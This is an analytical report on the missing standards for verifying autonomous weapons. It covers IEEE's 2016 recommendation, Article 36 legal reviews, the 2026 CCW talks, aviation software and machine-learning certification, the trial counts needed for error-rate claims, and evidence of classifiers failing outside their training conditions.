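# The missing standards for verifying the design of autonomous weapons

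## What the IEEE document said was missing

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some have been in service for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Before a military fields any new weapon, somebody has to judge whether it works and whether its use would be lawful. Engineers and lawyers have settled ways of doing this for a rifle or an artillery shell, but their methods are much less settled for a weapon that picks its own targets. In December 2016, a committee of engineers and scholars wrote, "There are no standards for design assurance verification of AWS."

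The line comes from IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest technical professional organisation and had over 400,000 members at the time. It also publishes technical standards, including the ones behind Wi-Fi. A standard sets out requirements that experts have agreed on for a product or process, so that a buyer or regulator can check a product against them. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* was a draft for public comment, not a standard. More than a hundred contributors wrote it, and eight committees each listed "issues" in their field and attached "candidate recommendations". IEEE expected some of the content to enter its formal standards process and had already approved three related projects, on ethical concerns in system design, transparency and data privacy.

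### The terms

As Conn reported in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even when an operator supervises it and can override it. Defensive systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome fit that description. They detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, and IEEE's committee noted that this leaves the operator little to decide except when to switch them off. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person keeps control of the critical functions.

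Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system, and the specification itself, are right for the real use. Suppose the specification for a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) forbids any attack outside a boundary on a map. Engineers verify the munition by showing that it does not attack outside the boundary. They validate it by checking, among other things, whether the boundary protects anyone when civilians drive in and out of it all day. A munition can pass verification and still fail validation. Design assurance is the wider set of planned activities and records that justify confidence in a design before anyone uses it.

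### The issue on page 78

The issue is the tenth of eleven in the weapons chapter and has five sentences and one reference. According to its background, there were no standards for guaranteeing that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons comply with the relevant law and ethics. IEEE's committee thought that checking compliance "should be feasible", and gave international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict that includes rules protecting civilians, as an example of what to check against. It recommended a comprehensive suite of verification and validation protocols, with humanitarian organisations and AI safety groups contributing to the technical requirements.

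Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Verification needs a written specification, and humanitarian law does not provide one. It obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it gives no error rate or minimum sensor resolution. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but these reviews produce a legal judgement, not an engineering test. Somebody has to turn the rules into requirements that an engineer can test, and the committee left open who would do that and how.

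Other parts of the same chapter come closer to a specification, and an engineer could verify most of what they ask for nearly as written. The committee wanted logs of who authorised what, tamper-proof storage for the authorisation signals, and markings on the weapon and in its software that identify whoever deployed it. It also wanted the hardware that keeps a human in the loop to be physically inseparable from the hardware that runs the weapon, so that nobody could easily convert the weapon to full autonomy later.

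Some of the other questions require numerical limits that nobody has set. For example, the committee did not settle how long permission to fire remains valid after an operator grants a weapon's request. It supposed that most people would accept a delay of under a second, but left open the case of several minutes. It also did not settle whether permission to attack a target lasts indefinitely or expires after a certain time or amount of ammunition. A standard would have to settle these points, or at least require each developer to settle them and justify the choices.

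### What a design standard does

The only resource the committee listed under the issue was ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machinery control systems. It is not about weapons, but it is a good example of the kind of standard the committee found lacking.

On a factory press with a guard that workers open to reach inside, the hazard is a crushed hand, and the safety function is to stop the press whenever the guard is open. The designer works out how dependable this function has to be by asking how severe the injury would be, how often workers are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it once something went wrong. The answers determine the required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The function needs level e if the press could crush a hand, workers reach into it constantly, and they would have no time to pull back.

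Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job:

| Performance level | Average probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | from 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years of continuous running |
| e | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years of continuous running |

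To reach the required level, the designer has to follow rules on the structure of the circuit (such as using two independent channels, so that one fault does not disable the stop), the reliability of the components, how many of its own faults the system detects, and failures that could disable both channels at once. The designer must then show through calculations, analysis and tests that the finished system achieves the level. The committee cited the 2015 edition, and ISO's 2023 edition keeps the five levels.

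A hazard leads to a requirement, the requirement to design rules, and the rules to evidence that an outsider can inspect. Someone worried about autonomous weapons would understandably want the same process, but it depends on knowing what correct behaviour is. A press must always stop when its guard is open, so a dangerous outcome can occur only if something breaks or someone designed the stop function badly.

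An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target even when every part works and a reliability engineer would count no failure. For example, the camera can deliver a sharp image of an ambulance and the processor can run without a fault, but the classifier can still label the ambulance as a target because its training makes that label the most likely.

A rate per hour also doesn't describe the weapon as it does the press, because the weapon's rate depends on where it is used. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a military one. Above a desert track with one civilian vehicle an hour, it would make one mistaken attack in 10,000 hours, which is right at the edge of level a. Above a city road with 1,000 an hour, it would make one every ten hours, which is off the scale. The error rate per vehicle will not stay constant either, because opponents use decoys and camouflage,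 and components that learned from data can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) makes this point more generally: a weapon is reliable only for a given task in the hands of a given user. If that is right, a standard for autonomous weapons would have to certify the weapon together with its approved conditions of use, rather than alone as one certifies a press. Those conditions are the targets, terrain, weather, duration and opponents.

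Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) add in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an error in one component can cause errors in others, often indirectly, which makes the cause hard to find even afterwards. Their worked example is a targeting system that recognises faces, postures or behaviour. One question they would ask its testers is whether it can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, because the law forbids attacking such a person. A perfect score on matching faces would not answer that question.

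### Whether a standard would legitimise the weapons

In the same chapter that asked for verification standards, IEEE's committee called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. This is the disputed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over each attack to answer for it. The committee also said it was unethical to design weapons beyond such control for offensive use or to kill people.

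The committee did not condemn every autonomous weapon. It accepted semi-autonomous weapons and defensive ones aimed at objects, such as missile interceptors, as long as a commander is present and understands the situation on the ground. Those weapons also need verifying, and calling for that does not contradict the committee's objections to other weapons. But the recommendation covers autonomous weapons in general and does not exclude the unacceptable ones, so the contradiction is only partly resolved.

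The worry is that a standard would make autonomous weapons respectable. The committee warned that legitimising their development sets dangerous precedents, but it was referring to the major powers' adoption of the weapons and did not mention standards. The warning is easy to extend to standards, because a manufacturer can advertise a certificate and a defence ministry can cite it when critics object. People would then argue about whether a weapon passed instead of whether anyone should have it. Engineers who joined the drafting to restrain the technology would have helped manufacturers sell it.

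The reply is that a standard also gives people grounds to refuse a weapon. When nobody has agreed what doing well in trials means, it is hard to contradict a developer who says that a weapon has done well. A standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce the evidence before the weapon is approved. *Taming the Killer Robot* takes this side. It argues for international legal and ethical standards covering each instance of design, development and deployment, modelled partly on the codes for civilian drones and self-driving cars, and claims that this would be more politically effective and more moral than an indiscriminate ban.

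Which of these happens seems to depend mostly on what goes into the standard. If the standard requires human control, a weapon without it fails however accurate it is, and the committee's ethical limit is enforced. If the standard covers only accuracy and reliability, a weapon that the committee called unethical could pass. It also matters who has the authority to reject a weapon. IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and a voluntary standard would do little to stop a government that wants the weapon. The reply therefore works best for a standard that is already part of a binding approval process, and nobody was offering one in 2016.

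### What became of the issue

The second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2017, again has eleven issues in its weapons chapter, but none under the heading of design assurance. Parts of the subject still appear in other issues. Issue 2 covers legal review when a military upgrades an existing weapon. Issue 6 sets out duties for the buyer, the contractor, the body that accepts the weapon and the commander who uses it. Issue 11 concerns predictability, which developers should state with numerical confidence levels.

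In some ways this was an improvement, because the 2016 issue had not assigned duties to anyone. But the call for a single suite of protocols was no longer a separate item. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second version lists seven aims for weapons, including human control, audit trails and behaviour that operators can predict, but not a verification standard. It also lists eleven standards projects inspired by the initiative, numbered P7000 to P7010. None is about weapons. The closest is probably P7009, on fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which would also be desirable in a weapon.

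The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019 after two drafts, has no weapons chapter. The editors explained in the acknowledgements that they had left out the work of three committees, including the weapons committee, "for timing reasons", and that IEEE might publish the chapters later, once they had passed review. More than two years later, the weapons chapter was still under development, according to *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021).

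By then the work had moved to another group. In May 2021 the IEEE Standards Association published a report by Bloch and colleagues on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. Miracchi and colleagues describe it as ten roughly sequential steps. Clear technical definitions come first because nobody can state specific legal obligations without them, and those obligations have to be in place before anyone can write guidelines for design, testing, operation and verification. This partly explains why the 2016 recommendation had stalled, since the committee had asked for guidelines while people still disagreed about the definitions.

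A successor group produced IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (October 2024), a white paper on military systems. It aims to help people identify the technical considerations that legal requirements depend on and determine which humans are responsible at each stage of a system's life. Conn and colleagues value it for locating the main points at which humans make decisions, from research through procurement and testing to use. This is useful for design assurance because someone must be responsible for the evidence. But knowing who decides whether a targeting system is good enough does not provide the criteria for that decision, which a standard like ISO 13849-1 supplies for a press.

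Conn and colleagues build on the white paper in a way that would change the 2016 request. They doubt that autonomous weapons can sensibly be regulated as a class, because developers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. They would instead assess individual capabilities, such as navigation or facial recognition. A public international database would list each capability with its intended uses, programming techniques and known risks, and each weapon's developer would keep a fuller, probably secret database covering design through deployment. One advantage is that people can start without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. The weakness, which they raise themselves, is that capabilities interact. The developer's database does include a question for testers about interactions, but with no threshold attached.

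This work had produced no weapons standard by September 2025, when IEEE's listing for the white paper showed that the group behind it had no active standards and no authorised projects to develop one. The listing covers only that group. IEEE standards usually take several years from authorisation to publication, so the group is very unlikely to publish one by December 2026.

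## Reviewing whether the weapon is lawful

Without an engineering standard, the closest thing to a compulsory examination of a new weapon's design is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires each state that has joined the Protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, such as targeting software or attacks by swarms of drones.

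### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads the duty as requiring a light review when a state first studies a weapon, a more intensive one during development, and another before the weapon enters service. According to Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, a state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, published that non-binding guide to help states carry out the duty.

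Article 36 leaves almost everything else to the state. It prescribes no method or minimum evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the result. Some states have standing committees, but a single official could do the review. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could do it with a legal adviser, but doubts this would work for a complicated AI system, because a commander in the field can't easily consult the engineers. Most states understandably keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a review was rigorous.

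It is also hard to know how many states conduct legal reviews. *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, put the number known to do so at fewer than 20, and Buchan still relied on that count in 2026. Even if all of those states were parties to the treaty, they would make up fewer than one party in eight. The true number may be higher, since states don't have to announce their reviews, but it would have to be much higher for the duty to count as widely observed.

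The United States and Israel are outside the Protocol but review weapons anyway. The United States does so under Defense Department policy, and has expressly said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but it does not accept a duty to conduct them either. The ICRC disagrees with both. It argues that the Geneva Conventions themselves require every state to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and that a state could hardly do so without checking its weapons. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks it yields a narrower duty, to check a weapon against humanitarian law before fielding it. Article 36 covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, and applies from the time the state first studies a weapon.

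### A review in order

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a loitering munition that searches an area for military vehicles and attacks what its image classifier picks out. The lawyer reviewing it first needs a description of the weapon and its conditions of use. Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so the description determines what they assess. "Attacks military vehicles" is too vague because it covers uses as different as half an hour over open desert in daylight and a night over a town.

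The description must also specify what counts as part of the weapon. When the Netherlands and Switzerland review a missile, they include any targeting sensor that is part of the missile system. Software that only suggests targets to people is harder to classify. Buchan would review it as a means of warfare, and gives the example of Lavender, which Israel has used to mark suspected militants for human analysts to check. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so what counts as part of the system matters much more there.

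Reviewers next check whether a specific ban applies. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, but a particular design could fall under an existing ban. A version of the munition that waited on the ground and exploded when a person came near might count as an anti-personnel mine, which many states have agreed never to use.

If no specific ban applies, the lawyer turns to the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and autonomy makes little difference to it because the injury comes from the warhead. Another forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which includes those that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A munition whose classifier could not tell a tank from a bus in any setting would break this rule, but one that can do so in the desert and not in a town isn't indiscriminate by nature, so the lawyer has to continue the review.

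For a rifle, applying most of the remaining law is up to the commander. The attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions). Each rule depends on the circumstances of the attack, which the commander knows and a ministry lawyer does not. But the commander who launches an autonomous munition may never see the vehicle it hits. The engineers made part of the decision to attack months earlier, when they chose the training data and the confidence threshold for an attack.

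Perhaps the most important disagreement about Article 36 is how far a review should go into these three rules. Buchan leaves them mainly to the commander but wants reviewers to examine whether the weapon makes them harder to obey, and to attach conditions if it does. A stricter reviewer would say that if a weapon performs part of the targeting, it must be shown to meet the rules for that part before anyone approves it. The stricter view seems right for distinction, which depends heavily on a classifier that engineers can test in advance. It is less convincing for proportionality, because nobody can know in advance how much military value destroying a given vehicle will have at the time of an attack. For proportionality, a review can at most make sure that a person decides, or confine the weapon to places with hardly any civilians.

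Restrictions are therefore the most useful product of many reviews. Lawand recommends writing them into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the conditions where it works. This checklist is close to the certificate that a design standard would have to provide, which would cover both the weapon and its conditions of use. But the reviewer has no agreed criteria for deciding whether the weapon works in given conditions.

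Buchan also acknowledges that the evidence can be weak. Besides the problems of unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception, a neural network may perform very well in tests for reasons nobody can explain, or keep learning after the tests. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer on these points. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defensive use or predictable surroundings, insist on direct human control, or refuse approval. This is sensible, but Article 36 does not specify how much evidence meets that burden, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

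Some lawyers would also test weapons against the Martens Clause, an old provision that the Protocol repeats. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. If the clause were a rule in its own right, a reviewer might have to reject any weapon that kills people without a human decision, however accurate it was. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules.

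The last decision is which changes make the weapon "new" again. Buchan requires a fresh review only after a material change. A lighter airframe that saves fuel would not need one, but turning defensive cyber software into software that pursues attackers on their own networks would. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service. The difference matters a great deal for software that the developer retrains every few weeks, and somebody has to run new tests to judge whether each update is material.

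### From a legal rule to a number

Distinction is the obvious legal rule to try turning into something an engineer can measure. Suppose the munition will encounter 10,000 objects in its approved area, of which 100 are military. The classifier flags 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,900. It therefore flags 95 military objects and 99 civilian ones. If the munition attacked everything it flagged, 99 of its 194 attacks, about 51%, would be mistakes.

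Nothing about the classifier has to change for this figure to improve or collapse. It depends on how common military objects are:

| Military objects among 10,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged objects that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 on average | 99.9 on average | 9% |

Suppose the lawyer decides that at least 95 of every 100 flagged objects must be military. With 100 military objects in the area, the classifier may wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 others, or about 0.05%, a twentieth of its present rate. Alternatively, the ministry could restrict the munition to areas where at least a tenth of the objects are military, and an error rate of about 0.56% would then be low enough. Engineers can verify either requirement, and a better design and narrower conditions of use can substitute for each other.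 However, the 95% threshold is the lawyer's choice and does not come from the law.

Before relying on any such figure, the lawyer should ask the engineers where the 95% and the 1% came from and whether the test images resembled the approved terrain. The lawyer should also ask how they know what share of the objects there is military, and whether that share changes when refugees start using the road. The nature of the 99 mistakes matters too. If they were all abandoned tractors, attacking them would waste ammunition, but if the classifier flags every ambulance of a certain make, it has a lethal fault that a good average doesn't reveal. The five military objects that the classifier missed matter to the commander but have little bearing on the legal review. The lawyer should also ask what happens between a flag and an attack, since a person who checks each flag may catch many of the errors or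 may just learn to press yes. Even a correct "military" label doesn't make an object lawful to attack, since an army ambulance is a military vehicle that the law protects.

No agreed legal threshold exists, for several reasons. Humanitarian law mostly judges what people knew and did. An attacker who took every feasible precaution and still hit a civilian car has not necessarily broken the law, while a reckless one may have broken it even if the shell hit a tank. The civilian harm that counts as excessive also varies with the target, so a single tolerance for a parked lorry and a launcher about to fire on a city would be odd. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. Nobody has set an error rate for human soldiers either, so the popular demand that a machine should do at least as well as a person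 has no baseline. A threshold would also be a published rate of acceptable mistakes, which few governments are likely to want to endorse.

### What states agreed in 2026

States had a chance to narrow this uncertainty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, and it needed consensus to adopt anything.

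The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the group discussed in March 2026, says that states "should" conduct legal reviews and repeat them after modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It says they should also test the weapons, including with "realistic simulations" of use. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) records complaints at an earlier consultation that this wording turned obligations into recommendations. The complaint is fair about reviews, since Article 36 already obliges most states to conduct them. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objects on technical grounds that simulations give some indication of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but are not a reliable test of more complex ones.

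By September, the drafters had changed "should" to "must" for legal reviews, with the qualification that states act in accordance with their existing legal obligations. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows that states still disagreed about simulations. Ukraine wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the UK wanted them only "when necessary", because developers might establish a weapon's performance by other means. The UK also preferred to require a new review after a "material" change, a term reviewers already know.

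The debate over predictability and reliability came closest to defining the missing threshold. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard these words required. In response, France, Australia and several other states supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires predictability, since nobody can weigh the effects of an attack without foreseeing them. That seems correct, but it does not establish how predictable a weapon must be before testers can stop testing.

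The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that "must" reflected only the obligations each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on legal reviews gave it no new duty under Article 36. Ukraine had hoped for more, describing reviews as an emerging standard that the text could help to develop.

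The report's definition of an autonomous weapon might, perhaps by accident, expand what states have to review. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without human intervention, whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the combination can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to review a sensor merely because it could send data to an autonomous weapon, and no reviewer could list in advance every combination to test.

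The report went to the Convention's Review Conference in November. By then Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, and early in the conference a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night, as Russia refused to accept either the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the consensus requirement allows any one state to block it.

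### Whether existing law is enough

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia argued against new rules at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control. It also expects such weapons to reduce the harm of war. There are reasonable arguments for relying on existing law that don't depend on trusting Russia. The law's general rules have covered many weapons that their drafters never imagined, whereas a treaty written around the technology of 2026 could quickly become outdated. A national reviewer can also see secret test data that no international body would get. The UK supports further work within the Convention and sees particular value in states voluntarily exchanging their review practices,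 which would build confidence without revealing details of the weapons.

If fewer than 20 states are known to conduct reviews, the claim that national reviews suffice is weak, because most states may not conduct them at all. States that do conduct reviews each set their own standard of evidence in private. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

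The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposes binding rules in two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC cites the Convention's ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, since states agreed to it before those weapons had spread. It also expects clear rules to save developers from costly redesigns.

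The second tier is more promising for design assurance because an engineer can verify limits on duration and area, and a reviewer in any country could read the result in the same way. "Unpredictable" would have the same problem as "sufficiently reliable" unless states attached a test to it. Making the rules binding would not be enough unless others could see whether states comply. Article 36 has been binding on its parties for decades, and most of them have still not shown that they conduct any reviews.

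## Verifying the parts that learned from data

The lawyer reviewing the loitering munition relied on the engineers for the classifier's error rates. These are hard to establish because a classifier is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Civil aviation is a good place to start because it has a demanding standard for ordinary software and is trying to write one for machine learning.

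### How aviation checks ordinary software

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for software on aircraft. It grades software by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could crash the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

For example, the munition must never attack outside its map boundary. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, such as how to compare the current position with the boundary and what to do if the position signal drops out, and programmers write code for each one. Requirements and code must be linked so that a reviewer can find the code that fulfils any requirement and the reason for any piece of code.

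Testers then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

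*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178C as proof that very complex systems can have quantitative safety thresholds, and calls for the same for AI. This slightly overstates what DO-178C does, because the standard does not produce a failure rate for software. It gives confidence by requiring developers to account for all the code, and that approach does not carry over to a classifier.

### Why this fails for a classifier

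A classifier also runs on code, which engineers can verify in the usual way. But that code only multiplies and adds numbers, and the same lines run whether the camera sees a tank or a bus. The classifier distinguishes the two using thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training. No line of code states what counts as a tank, so the reviewer can't trace the requirement to the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the training process and the weights have replaced the source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

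Measuring coverage is even less useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every image exercises practically every part of the network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A tester could therefore meet a coverage requirement for a munition by showing it one photograph of a tank.

An image classifier is hard to verify by testing because a correct label on one image guarantees little about the next. With the boundary code, a tester can argue that two positions well inside the line take the same path through the program, so one test can stand for both. Nobody has an equally good argument for letting one photograph of a tank stand for another. Some people attribute this difficulty to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* notes that a model can give different outputs for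 identical inputs, which is true of language models that sample their answers, but an image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same label every time.

### The aviation standard for machine learning

In 2019 the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to deal with this. Its standard, ARP6983 in SAE's numbering and ED-324 in EUROCAE's, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation from that August, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

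The draft shifts much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. Developers would set quality criteria for the data, keep separate datasets for training and testing, check the trained model against its requirements, and show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory. For the munition, developers might specify that the data must include snow, dusk and ambulances, then check that it does.

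According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The concern seems fair, since a careful process can still produce a classifier that mistakes ambulances for targets. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

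The bigger limitation for weapons is that the standard's first edition stops at level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where aviation places failures that could kill people. Even if somebody adapted the standard for weapons, it would therefore not cover a classifier that chooses what to attack. The FAA has already agreed on a method for approving one neural network, but that network is at level D because it suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions.

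The draft also covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The FAA calls these "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the munition's classifier is frozen, every copy has those weights, at least until somebody installs an update. If it keeps learning, each copy can change differently, and an opponent can influence what it learns from. Tests before deployment would then provide little evidence of how the weapon will behave when it attacks.

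Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, is a separate matter, because developers can freeze that kind of system too. EUROCAE plans a report on it for mid-2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added the method to a concept paper in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), but by September the agency had still not answered the comments on its first proposed AI rules.

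### How many trials a claim needs

Without a finished standard, the most direct approach is to test the classifier many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials without failing. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a classifier as bad as p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

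(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claim: failure rate below | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row is roughly the limit on false alarms in the lawyer's example. To verify that the classifier meets it, the engineers would have to test it on 5,990 civilian objects without a single false alarm.

The amount of testing needed is roughly three divided by p. The best performance level in the machinery standard requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so testing for it would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The designer of a factory press avoids this by calculating the failure rate from the known reliability of the parts, but nobody can do that calculation for a classifier's weights.

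Good systems also often fail the test. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit of 1%, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If testers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials. Restarting after each failure until a run has none would invalidate the test, because even a bad classifier would eventually pass by chance.

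The number of trials needed grows quickly when the test has to cover different conditions. Terrain, weather, light, distance and viewing angle, with four levels of each, make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one separately at the 1% level takes 306,176 trials. Testers could instead spread 299 trials at random over all the combinations, but the result would describe only the average. If the combinations are equally likely, there is about a 75% chance that none of the 299 trials lands on a given one, so the munition could fail every time in a foggy town at night, at a particular distance and viewing angle, without anyone noticing. Simulated trials are cheap, but somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic.

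The independence of test samples is also easy to overstate. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage taken from only 80 videos. None of the detectors came close to a perfect score, but if one had made no mistakes, 3,316 independent trials would support a claim that its error rate was below 0.09%, while 80 would support only a claim of below 3.7%. Frames from one video show much the same vehicles in the same weather, so the correct bound is probably nearer 3.7%.

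The formula's most fragile assumption is that the test cases resemble actual use. An opponent, unlike the weather, adapts to the weapon. Suppose a pattern of netting fools the classifier and appears in one ordinary scene in 10,000. Testers would probably miss it in 2,995 trials. If the opponent discovers it and puts the netting on every vehicle, the failure rate rises from near zero to near 100 percent, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Running more of the same trials would not help. IEEE's 2017 draft called for developers to state predictability with numerical confidence levels, and this calculation provides them, but only for the conditions tested.

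### From test data to the field

The best-known military example of this problem comes from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which in December 2021 reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target recognition program. At first the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor with a slanting view. Its developers then switched it to a different sensor, which looked almost straight down, and it had to find several missiles. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

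The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the common account of a fall from 90% to 25% is mistaken. Simpson also did not give the number of test images, and the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once. This is a useful anecdote about misplaced confidence, but it is five years old and a poor measurement.

Better measurements now exist. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works through cloud and at night. The training images showed the vehicles in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those settings, but 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland settings, where guessing would be right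 2.5% of the time.

Shaya also blanked out parts of the images and found that the background was much of the reason. On an older set with ten types of military vehicle, a network shown only a thin frame of background still reached 73.3% accuracy, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. On the civilian set, removing the background raised accuracy in the new settings from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, and scored 16.8% in the new settings.

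Viewing angle also mattered a great deal. With the same amount of training data, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Shaya then gave most vehicle types training images at the test angle but left a few out. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised the missing types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It mostly mistook them for the types that had such images. This is worrying for a weapon because an army may well have more pictures of enemy tanks than of local tractors and ambulances.

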